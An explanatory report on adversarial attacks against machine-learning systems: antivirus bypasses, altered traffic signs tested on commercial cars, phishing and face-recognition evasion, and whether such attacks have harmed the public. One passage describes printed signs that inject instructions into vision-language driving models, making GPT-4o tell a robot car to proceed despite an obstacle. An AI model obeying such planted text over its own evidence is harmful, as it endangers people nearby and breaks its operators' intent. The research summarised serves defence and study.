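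The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, described the attack in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It put the reported success rate at about 85%, noted that Cylance's internal tests had found 50%, and judged that an attacker would need little effort either way. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who tried five altered files would get at least one through about 97% of the time, if each file's result were independent of the others.

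The centre expected the update to block the text Skylight had used and make similar attacks harder to find, but not to solve the underlying problem. It thought the remaining features would "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on attacks against face recognition and the vision systems of self-driving cars, and admitted that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would limit an attacker more than in those cases. Three months later, Pierazzi and colleagues provided some evidence with an Android attack, which suggested that attackers have plenty of room to change software without breaking it.

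The Cylance demonstration required fewer assumptions than the stop-sign experiments. The researchers attacked a product that companies were using, as sold, and their results did not depend on printing, cameras or weather. But the published success rates measure only how the detector classified files, not whether the malicious programs would have got past a computer's other defences.

### What a fallible detector is still worth

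According to SearchSecurity, Ashkenazy thought that antivirus products from Symantec and Trend Micro relied too little on AI to be at risk from this kind of attack. Skylight wanted to test what it saw as a belief in AI as a "silver bullet". It recommended using machine learning mainly for unknown threats, with older methods as a check. It conceded that such a product would need more updates and more computing power, both of which AI-based antivirus was supposed to reduce. Even several layers of detection can miss a file, as Joyce and colleagues' 2025 collection of initially undetected malware shows.

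Gilmer and colleagues accept that malware detectors face determined opponents, but they find this less alarming than the attacks' success rates might suggest. Companies often install such detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker could fool them. A detector can still catch known types of malware from unskilled criminals, or send each suspicious file to the right expert. It can also make attacks harder if it relies on features that are difficult to change. Gilmer and colleagues are more critical of research that claims to protect malware detectors by assuming that the attacker will change only a few features. Malware writers control the whole program, and skilled ones already produce viruses that encrypt their contents and vary from copy to copy.

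The cost condition in Dalvi and colleagues' game shows how a detector that is easy to fool can still deter people if its maker blocks new disguises quickly. Suppose a disguise costs $3,000 to develop and earns a criminal $1,000 for every week that it works. If it lasts ten weeks, the criminal makes $7,000. If the detector's maker blocks it after two weeks, the criminal loses $1,000.

That deterrent weakens when criminals share the expense. If 20 of them split the same $3,000, each pays $150 and profits even if the disguise lasts only two weeks, provided they do not compete for the same victims. But defenders may notice a shared disguise sooner, since more copies circulate. Biggio and Roli describe an underground economy in which unskilled attackers already vary their attacks with ready-made tools, such as kits that break into legitimate websites and hide phishing pages there.

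## Does a fooled model make a vehicle behave dangerously?

Most of the stop-sign experiments described so far produced a wrong label that no vehicle acted on. Since then, researchers have tested commercial cars with altered signs and road markings, and used simulators to find out whether a missed sign makes a car drive through a junction. Most attacks that worked on research models failed on commercial cars. A few worked every time, and in two tests stickers or tape made a Tesla speed up or change lanes.

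### Hiding signs from commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports the broadest test. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They did not reveal which car gave which result, under an agreement with the manufacturers. Each car used a camera to read traffic signs and showed them to the driver on a display. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both, so the team had five combinations of car and sign to attack.

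Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks that had already fooled models other than the ones they were designed for. These were Robust Physical Perturbations, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 attack called FTE, which had reportedly fooled one unnamed commercial car. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and checked that they worked about as well as reported, or better. Because they had no access to the cars' models, they designed each pattern against one of two public object detectors, YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, and relied on it transferring to the cars. They ran 30 tests, one for each combination of the three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign.

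The researchers put the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, started each car about 50 metres away and drove past at 5 miles an hour, the site's speed limit. They repeated every test three times. An attack succeeded if the display did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or did not show the new limit as the car passed a 25 mph sign. The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

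| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Tests in which it fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks were against stop-sign recognition in the car that could read both stop signs and speed-limit signs. Each of the two patterns hid the stop sign in all three runs. The other four stop-sign patterns failed on that car, as did all six speed-limit patterns. Published transfer rates predicted these results poorly, since the attack with the lowest rate fooled a car and the one with the highest rate fooled none.

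The low average is reassuring about someone who puts a pattern on a sign and hopes it works on whatever car comes past. It is less reassuring about an attacker who prepares by renting a popular model and testing patterns on it in private, as the researchers did. Two of six patterns worked against one car's stop-sign function.

Three runs per test leave some doubt about the failures too. A pattern that worked half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may involve patterns that work some of the time. Wang and colleagues said they did not do more runs because each car already took more than two hours and the light would have changed during a longer session. They estimated that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it adds up the sales of five brands,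 one of which they did not test, and assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its cars.

The test also stopped at the display, and nobody measured whether a car would have braked.

### Cars that remember a sign

While looking for the cause of so many failures, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep signs in memory after they are hidden. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. The stop-sign display stayed on until the car had passed the spot, and the speed limit appeared as the car went by. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds. Wang and colleagues call the longer memory spatial memorisation, because the car drops the sign when it reaches a certain place rather than after a set time.

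A simplified case gives an idea of how much harder this makes hiding a sign than faking one. Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and that one detection is enough for it to remember the sign. An attack that hides a real sign has to work all 20 times. If it works 90% of the time at each moment, its chance of success is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. If it works just 10% of the time at each moment, it fails at all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, so its chance of success is:

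1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

In practice, the moments are correlated, since a pattern that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19. If the first moment determined all the others, the two chances would be 90% and 10%, the same as for a single moment. The chances for actual cars lie somewhere between these figures and those for independent moments.

Wang and colleagues used a more detailed measure, which they called SysHA for hiding attacks. It replaces the single success rate with rates measured at different distances, and takes account of the car's speed:

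SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ, where k = d ÷ (n × v × t)

Here d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, divided into n equal stretches, and f₁ to fₙ are the shares of frames in each stretch in which the attack works. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign, so the exponent k is the number of chances it has to store the sign in each stretch.

In one of the team's measurements, Robust Physical Perturbations hid a stop sign from the detector it was designed for in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames, in six successive five-metre stretches starting at the sign. These rates average 56.8%. But a car travelling at 10 metres a second that needs half a second to store a sign has one chance to do so in each stretch, so k is 1. Multiplying the six rates gives a success rate of about 0.7%, mainly because the attack was so weak between 5 and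 15 metres. Wang and colleagues averaged their measure over speeds of 25 to 35 miles an hour and storage times of up to one second, and obtained 6.6%. The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* did better, at 45.1%, compared with its frame-by-frame average of 87.1%.

For attacks that make a sign appear, the measure is one minus the product of the failure rates. The appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* scored 87.6% on the detector it was designed for and averaged 64.2% when transferred to six others. The same paper's hiding attack scored 45.1% and 12.4%, respectively, although it had ranked ahead of the appearing attack when success was measured by counting frames.

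The formula also shows that slow driving in the parking-roof test may have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 miles an hour. If it needs one second to store a sign, it has about 22 chances to do so at the lower speed and four at the higher one. A pattern with a 90% success rate at each chance would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time on the roof and 66% of the time on the road.

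But memory cannot explain all the failed attacks. None of the six stop-sign patterns fooled the one car that did not keep the sign in memory, and the car that the researchers fooled had a memory. Poor transfer must account for at least some of the difference between research models and commercial ones.

### False signs on the dashboard

If one false detection is enough, an attacker would do better to fake a sign than to hide a real one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, which uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures that resemble logos or street art but that sign detectors classify as traffic signs. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

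The team drove two commercial cars of different brands past the pictures, ten times in each arrangement, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. In 97% of runs, the car showed a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour or a warning of children crossing. The team did not test false stop signs on these cars, partly because one could not recognise stop signs. A false speed limit on a dashboard may only puzzle the driver, but it becomes dangerous if the car sets its own speed by the signs it reads.

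The only car shown to act on one of the pictures was simulated. It made an unnecessary stop for a DiffSign picture in all ten runs and never stopped for the earlier attacks. Ma and colleagues attributed the difference to detection range. In their outdoor measurements, a detector recognised the DiffSign picture as a stop sign from 30 metres away but the pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing* only from about 15 metres, which left a moving car little time to respond. Storing detected signs for longer would not help the attacker if the car first detects the sign too late to brake.

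The team also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one. But just 41% thought a DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life.

### From missed frames to missed stops

Many studies still test only the model. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, placed patterns around the edges of traffic signs, where drivers are less likely to look, and reported that the patterns fooled sign classifiers up to 90% of the time. Whether these errors endanger anyone depends on how the rest of the car responds to them.

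*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examines how detection errors affect a car's driving. Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with published adversarial patterns and filmed them as a driver would see them at the roadside, from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance, then made a simulated car miss its stop sign at the same rates. The car tracked objects across frames, planned its route with software from Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, and drove at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour.

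The team tested five pairings of attack and detector, and the attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames. Yet the simulated car did not drive through the stop line in any of the ten runs at each speed. The car was usually tracking the sign before it had to brake.

The highest of those rates also overstated the attack's effect. It came from using Robust Physical Perturbations against YOLO v2, a detector that could not find even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. Five of the nine stretches of road therefore counted as almost complete successes, even though the detector missed unaltered signs there too. Between 10 and 20 metres, where the detector sometimes found the unaltered sign, it found the altered one slightly more often.

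Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's need to stop. During a steady approach, a sign looks small most of the time. The time it spends at any apparent size s is proportional to 1/s², so it appears 30 pixels across about four times as often as 60. Earlier methods had given all sizes equal weight when calculating a pattern. The team instead weighted sizes by how often they appear, and ignored distances too short for the car to stop, because hiding the sign there gains the attacker nothing.

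The redesigned patterns made the simulated car run the stop sign in about 70% of trials on average, but the rate varied widely with speed. When the car used YOLO v5, it ran the sign in every trial at 35 miles an hour but in only one out of ten at 25, and even that took a further adjustment to the pattern. A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, so the attacker can succeed by hiding the sign only while it is far away and looks small.

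The older attacks' results also depended on the car. When the team varied the tracker and braking strength at 35 miles an hour, the original FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, all of them with gentle braking. The redesigned version reached 98%. The original stop-sign patterns were largely harmless, but a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector caused the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs. The redesigned pattern raised this to 82%.

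Full knowledge of the detector helped these attackers. But the simulation probably hindered them by dropping detections at random, frame by frame, so a correct detection always came soon after a miss. A real sticker is more likely to cause the long runs of misses that make a tracker lose a sign.

### Two attacks that moved a Tesla

Few researchers have reported what an attack made a real car do. In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, published tests of lane-keeping in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software from 2018. The researchers had broken into the car's software to study how it recognised lanes. They first hid a real lane marking, but this took so many patches that a driver would notice them. They then placed three small stickers on the road. The software took these for a lane marking, and the car steered into the lane for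 oncoming traffic.

In this test too, it was easier to make the system detect something that wasn't there than to make it miss something that was. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. That safeguard depends on the driver paying attention and having enough time to react. The test involved one car and one version of its software, so it cannot show how later Teslas would behave.

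In February 2020, the security company McAfee described a simpler attack on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, both with first-generation Autopilot hardware and a Mobileye camera system. A strip of black tape about two inches long extended the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the car read the limit as 85. When the driver switched on a cruise-control feature that adopts the detected limit, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The driver braked before it reached that speed.

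The car sped up only when the driver first engaged the feature after passing the sign. McAfee also found that a newer Mobileye camera was not susceptible, and Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in its new cars several years earlier. Mobileye objected that the altered sign could also mislead a person. A person might misread the digit but would probably doubt a limit of 85 on a road where everyone else was driving at 35, whereas the car either had no such check or had one that failed.

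These two tests are the strongest cases of a fooled model changing how a real car moved. Neither involved a robotaxi. In both, the attack worked because a driver had let the software control steering or speed, and that driver remained the safeguard.

### Driving models that obey written signs

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. Because the model can read, an attacker may be able to give it orders on a readable sign. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed such signs in *CHAI* and tested them on DriveLM, a system that chooses an action after a model answers a series of questions about the road.

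OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the action the attackers wanted in about 82% of pictures with a sign, including pictures the team had not used to design the signs. Without a sign, it chose that action in 2% to 6% of pictures. InternVL, a smaller open-weight model, chose it in 51% to 55% of pictures with a sign and 29% to 33% without one, so the signs had much less effect on it.

Burbano and colleagues then printed the signs and used a small robot car with a second robot blocking its path. GPT-4o told the car to continue in about 4% of pictures without a sign. The figure rose to 88% when the sign was on the obstacle and to 92.5% when the sign stood to one side. In one case, the model's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but cited the sign as evidence that going forward was safe.

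In this case, the model read the sign correctly and detected the obstacle, but it followed a stranger's sign over the evidence from its own camera. Unlike stickers on a stop sign, which exploit a model's failure to see what a person sees, a written order can fool a model because it reads well. Burbano and colleagues suggested that their signs transferred to new pictures more reliably with GPT-4o than with InternVL because GPT-4o reads better. Improving a model's vision would therefore not remove this weakness and might make it worse.

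Bystanders can read the signs too, which makes this attack easier to notice than one that uses stickers. But signs in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in tests, so people nearby might not understand them. The attacker needed to know the system's instructions to the model and to test many wordings and colours in advance, but did not need access to the model's internals. Some plain signs failed, including one that told DriveLM to go when it correctly stopped for pedestrians.

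A car cannot simply ignore written signs, because one that says to turn right may be directing traffic around a roadblock. The same words in the wrong place may send a vehicle off a cliff. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both helpful and misleading signs. The models read well but often made little use of signs in their plans. Models with better spatial perception followed misleading signs more readily than helpful safety warnings. Much of the testing involved picture editing and household robots, so the results show a general weakness but do not measure how often a car would go wrong.

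Neither team tested a production car, where other software might override the language model. But the robot-car experiment shows that a printed sign can affect a vehicle's choice of action without its effect first having to pass through a tracker and a planner.

### Failures without an attacker

Accidents provide better evidence of how misperception can harm people. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, described earlier, began with errors that resemble the result of an attack. According to the NTSB's final report, the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its sensors detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software changed its label for her several times, classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle.

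Whenever the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as stationary or as moving along the road, when she was walking across it. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to reduce false alarms, and had disabled the vehicle's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared, the hard braking in the 2023 simulation, stops from 44 miles an hour in a little over three seconds, so a correct prediction in the first two seconds would have left enough time to stop.

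The crash shows that perception errors can pass through every later stage and kill someone. It also makes the 2023 simulation less reassuring. In that simulation, scattered correct detections kept the stop sign in the car's memory, but in Uber's software, unstable labels erased that kind of memory, so an attack that worked on only some frames might have been enough to cause harm. But nobody had arranged the woman's appearance to confuse the car, so the crash doesn't show how easily an attacker could produce the same errors on purpose. Uber was also responsible for the delay and the disabled brakes, which were not classifier errors.

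More recent failures involve Waymo's robotaxis. In September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board drove past the extended stop arm of a school bus in Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

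The error in these incidents may have been in the software's decision to continue rather than in its reading of the bus's signals. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo stated that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus turned off its lights or withdrew its stop arm, so the software had evidently detected something that required a stop. A human remote assistant contributed to an Austin incident on 12 January 2026, which did not result in a crash. The NTSB found that the car had sent the assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active, and the assistant wrongly answered no.

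Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) cites an estimate that human drivers break school-bus stopping laws 42 million times a year, but a fair comparison would require knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported violations had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, as reported by St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

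Waymo's cars have also mishandled ordinary hazards other than school buses. In 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, according to NHTSA. NHTSA said another recall that year was issued because cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a safe car must cope with missing and misleading signs whether or not anyone attacks it. The requirement is sensible, but the recalled cars, which were already carrying passengers, did not fully meet it for flashing red lights or flooded roads, so it would be unwise to assume that all such cars meet it for altered signs. The recalls do not show an attacker how to cause these errors, because the hazards were real and nobody induced the errors deliberately.

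Waymo's school-bus failures illustrate how a weakness spreads through a fleet. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles because all of them ran the same software, and cars in two cities made the same kind of mistake. Waymo could update every car within weeks, while no authority could retrain human drivers that quickly. But cars kept passing stopped buses after the company had declared the repair complete.

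## Has anyone attacked the public this way?

People often fool classifiers on purpose, usually to steal money or to escape surveillance. Attempts to injure strangers are much harder to find. Two reviews of real attacks on machine learning, from 2022 and 2023, report no injury caused by an adversarial road sign.

There is almost no evidence of anyone using an adversarial example to cause a crash. There is plenty of evidence of researchers trying to expose weaknesses, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign in a car park, and of phishers trying to get fake login pages past filters. Records of attacks often mix events with these quite different purposes.

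### Searching the incident records

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports on AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a talk the following February, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence in the database of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

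Not every report in the database describes an attack on the public. IEEE Spectrum's article *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), for example, covers stop-sign stickers that Evtimov and colleagues tested in an experiment where a person drove the car. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, reduces the confusion between experiments and attacks by labelling each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized.

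In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) checked whether each supposedly real attack had happened outside academia, against the target's wishes and with malicious intent. They took most of their cases from MITRE's collection and added some well-known research papers. They left out cases that lacked a second detailed source or relied on human effort alone.

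None of the eight remaining cases involved a road sign. Three were academic experiments, and in three more, including the Cylance bypass, outsiders exposed a weakness. The seventh was Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. Only the eighth, a tax fraud in China, was a crime in which someone fooled a classifier for money.

### How much a missing record proves

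These searches could easily have missed an attack. A local news story about graffiti on a stop sign would probably not contain the words "adversarial machine learning". Both reviews are more than three years old, and neither examined crash investigations. A more recent paper on detecting network intruders, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and does not report a new search.

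An attack on a car might also be mistaken for an ordinary malfunction. Investigators would have to keep the altered sign and test it on the car's software to learn whether the alteration had caused the error. If the car had a driver, investigators might blame the crash on the driver's inattention and never test the sign.

A fatal crash involving a self-driving car receives far more scrutiny than a phishing page. After the Uber crash in Tempe, investigators worked out how the software had labelled the pedestrian in the seconds before impact. If a car ran a stop sign, a similar investigation could reveal that the software had classified the sign as a speed limit sign, which would be a good reason to inspect it.

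A simple calculation shows what a missing record can rule out. Suppose each harmful attack has a 10% chance of entering the public record as an attack, independently of the others. After n attacks, the chance that none has been recorded is:

0.9ⁿ

If each harmful attack independently had a 10% chance of being publicly reported, the chance that none would be reported would be 59% for five attacks and about 4% for 30. The 10% is invented, but any modest figure leads to a similar conclusion. The lack of reports is good evidence against frequent harmful attacks but poor evidence against a handful.

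Attackers have also had few targets. For most of the past decade, nearly every car that could recognize a stop sign had a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. The record from those years is weak evidence of what people will do once many cars respond to signs without a driver.

### Simpler ways to interfere with roads and cars

Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who wanted cars to miss a stop sign could simply knock it over. A crash in Florida shows that a fallen sign can be deadly, although nobody has proved that a person took the sign down.

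Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, a lorry hit a car at a junction in Hillsborough County and killed the three 18-year-olds inside. They had driven into the junction without stopping because the stop sign was lying on the ground. Police charged three young people who had been stealing road signs in the area. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, a jury convicted them of manslaughter and grand theft in May 1997, and the judge sentenced each to 15 years in prison. The Spokesman-Review reported that they admitted taking 19 signs "for a rush" but denied touching this one. The judge told one of them he did not believe they had meant to kill anyone.

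The evidence about the sign was disputed from the start. An expert for the defence thought something had pushed it over. A driver testified to seeing a lorry reverse towards the sign the day before the crash and finding the sign on the ground after lunch. In March 2001, an appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions because of improper comments in the prosecution's closing argument. Prosecutors dropped those charges two months later. The three had been free on bond during the appeal. They did community service for the thefts, and the court then dismissed those convictions too.

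The case also weakens the argument that drivers would report a fallen sign sooner than graffiti. At least 11 trial witnesses noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash and did not report it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). One said they "just went back to work, got busy". At a later hearing, several witnesses said the sign had been down for days. The evidence comes from a single junction in the 1990s, but it suggests that an attacker might not need to disguise the tampering.

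People who deliberately interfered with self-driving cars also used a crude method. In the summer of 2023, a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The group was protesting against the expansion of two robotaxi companies, Waymo and Cruise, and posted a video of the method on TikTok (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) attributes dozens of these incidents to the group over a few months. A reporter for Mission Local (2023) watched four members set off on bicycles at about 9:30 one evening and reach their third and last car at 10:40.

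The cones may not have caused any misclassification, since it is reasonable for a car to stop when there is an unexplained object on its bonnet. The protesters wanted publicity and stationary cars. A sticker that made robotaxis run stop signs would have endangered the cyclists and pedestrians they were campaigning for.

### How phishers get past a detector

The best evidence of people attacking a working classifier comes from the phishing study that NIST describes, in Apruzzese and colleagues' paper. The researchers obtained records from a commercial detector that checks whether web pages look like those of well-known companies. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, counting only the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. Two of the researchers checked about half of these and collected 100 possible adversarial examples. The detector had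 marked most of the other pages they checked as uncertain only because they differed from its training data, for instance by showing a company's new logo.

The tricks on the 100 pages were simple. The attackers changed the way the company's name was written on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20, and left out the company's name altogether on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. None of the tricks requires knowledge of a model's gradient, and phishers have used similar methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

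Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove how the attackers had made the pages without asking them. The sample also excluded any page optimised so well that the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence. The study is therefore strong evidence that crude tricks are common, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

Attackers have good reasons to prefer the crude tricks, because they usually cannot see a detector's score or find out why it blocked them. Facebook, for example, checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and abnormal activity before it classifies the content of a post. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which of these checks was responsible.

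Even attackers who can see a detector's score may not need gradients. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked to a person. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got every page past every detector. One of these teams was a single person who relied on knowledge of how web pages work and finished on the twelfth day.

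A phishing page that gets past a detector must still convince a person. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were so badly made that the researchers expected people to be suspicious. Participants recognised some pages easily, but others fooled almost everyone, including people with expertise in computing. Distorting a logo to confuse software therefore risks alerting the victim, but it doesn't always do so.

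### Face recognition, fraud and time sheets

The tax fraud that Raff and colleagues identified took place in Shanghai. According to Biometric Update, two people bought high-resolution photographs of strangers and animated them so the faces appeared to nod, blink and open their mouths. A government identity system accepted the animations as live people. The pair then used the stolen identities to issue fake tax invoices. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces MITRE's case studies, dates the start of the scheme to 2018 and classes it as an incident.

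Accounts differ on how much money was involved. PromptRiskDB reports that the pair collected $77 million. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives $76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices, which may be far more than the pair earned from them.

This counts as adversarial misclassification, but the criminals did not need a faint pattern calculated for a particular network. Other cases are equally direct. In 2019, two men fooled a local bank's face recognition and opened 76 fake accounts, according to a 2023 talk at the security conference Black Hat. In Wenzhou, China, local government employees wore printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025).

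### A car wrapped to confuse cameras

Some people who want to avoid surveillance use calculated patterns. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a brightly patterned vinyl wrap and had it driven past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. Flock's cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. The camera recorded the Yaris but reportedly did not classify it as a car. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen said he wanted to give people a way to "opt out of being tracked".

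Swearingen was also the source of the report that the wrap had worked, and of the figures of about 31 million tests and success against all 11 open-source detectors tried. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* notes that the wrapped car was tested only once, and that the media company that presented it had not yet released its video. The wrap therefore belongs with the laboratory demonstrations for now, although it is meant to help people evade cameras in daily life.

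Carscoops describes a clear sticker, demonstrated by the journalist Benn Jordan, that leaves a number plate readable to people but scrambles it for software. A driver who wants to avoid cameras has a reason to prefer the sticker to mud or a cover, which a police officer driving behind would see. This is closer to the case that Gilmer and colleagues looked for and did not find, in which an attacker needs a change that people will not notice.

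A pattern that hides a car from a surveillance camera might also hide it from the camera in the vehicle behind, so a driver who only wanted privacy could accidentally create a hazard. The Las Vegas test did not address this.

### What practitioners worry about

People who run machine-learning systems have mostly treated adversarial attacks as a low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five studies from 2020 to 2022. In the earliest, a study of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to answer questions about such attacks, and their main worry was that someone would corrupt their training data. Raff and colleagues note that only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to making models more robust. A 2021 study of apps found that 41% of those using machine learning did nothing to protect their models. The general response was "Why do so?" when researchers in 2022 asked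 hundreds of practitioners about defences against adversarial attacks.

Some of this indifference is a considered judgement. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that calculating an adversarial example takes less work than building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature. Many other attacks already got past detectors, so Berlin saw no reason to prioritise adversarial examples. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly concludes that much simpler attacks are more likely and just as hard to stop.

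But the surveys are poor evidence that attacks are rare. One developer admitted never having thought about securing a model, and such a developer would probably not recognise an attack. The surveys also ended in 2022, before many companies had built products on large language models. Confident forecasts that attacks would be common have no better support. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve corrupted training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues found nothing to suggest a share that large.

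### Who gains from a wrong label

The known attackers had something to gain each time a classifier made a mistake. The Shanghai fraudsters could issue more invoices, and the employees in Wenzhou could cover another absence. A phisher can also tolerate a high failure rate. Wang and colleagues achieved a success rate of about one in 15 when hiding signs from commercial cars. At that rate, a saboteur with one sign would probably fail, but a phisher with 1,000 pages would get about 67 of them past the filter and lose very little on the rest.

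Someone who alters a road sign has to visit it in person, risks arrest and earns nothing if a stranger crashes. They also cannot choose who gets hurt. People who want to hurt strangers have easier and more certain methods.

These incentives would change if an attacker could profit from a crash or choose the victim. A criminal might threaten a robotaxi company with a pattern that its whole fleet misreads, or a stalker might learn the route one passenger takes every morning. A government might want to disrupt another country's transport without an obvious act of war. Raff and colleagues consider adversarial attacks a special risk for governments, because hostile states have the resources to pursue many methods at once. They also expect that as organisations fix their ordinary security problems, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way to attack them.

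Several discoveries would show that such attacks had begun. Investigators might recover a pattern from a crash site and reproduce the car's error with it, or police might find the same pattern on signs in several places. An extortion demand with a working demonstration would also be strong evidence. State sabotage would be the hardest to detect from public records, because the attacker would try to make it look accidental and the victim might keep the investigation secret.

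Attacks could also become more common if they took less effort, even without a new motive. Swearingen developed the camera-defeating patterns at home in about a year and reports that the system now produces new ones every minute. If someone published patterns that worked on popular cars, using one would take no more skill than stealing a road sign, which the three defendants in Florida did for fun.

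## How the stakes differ between physical and digital systems

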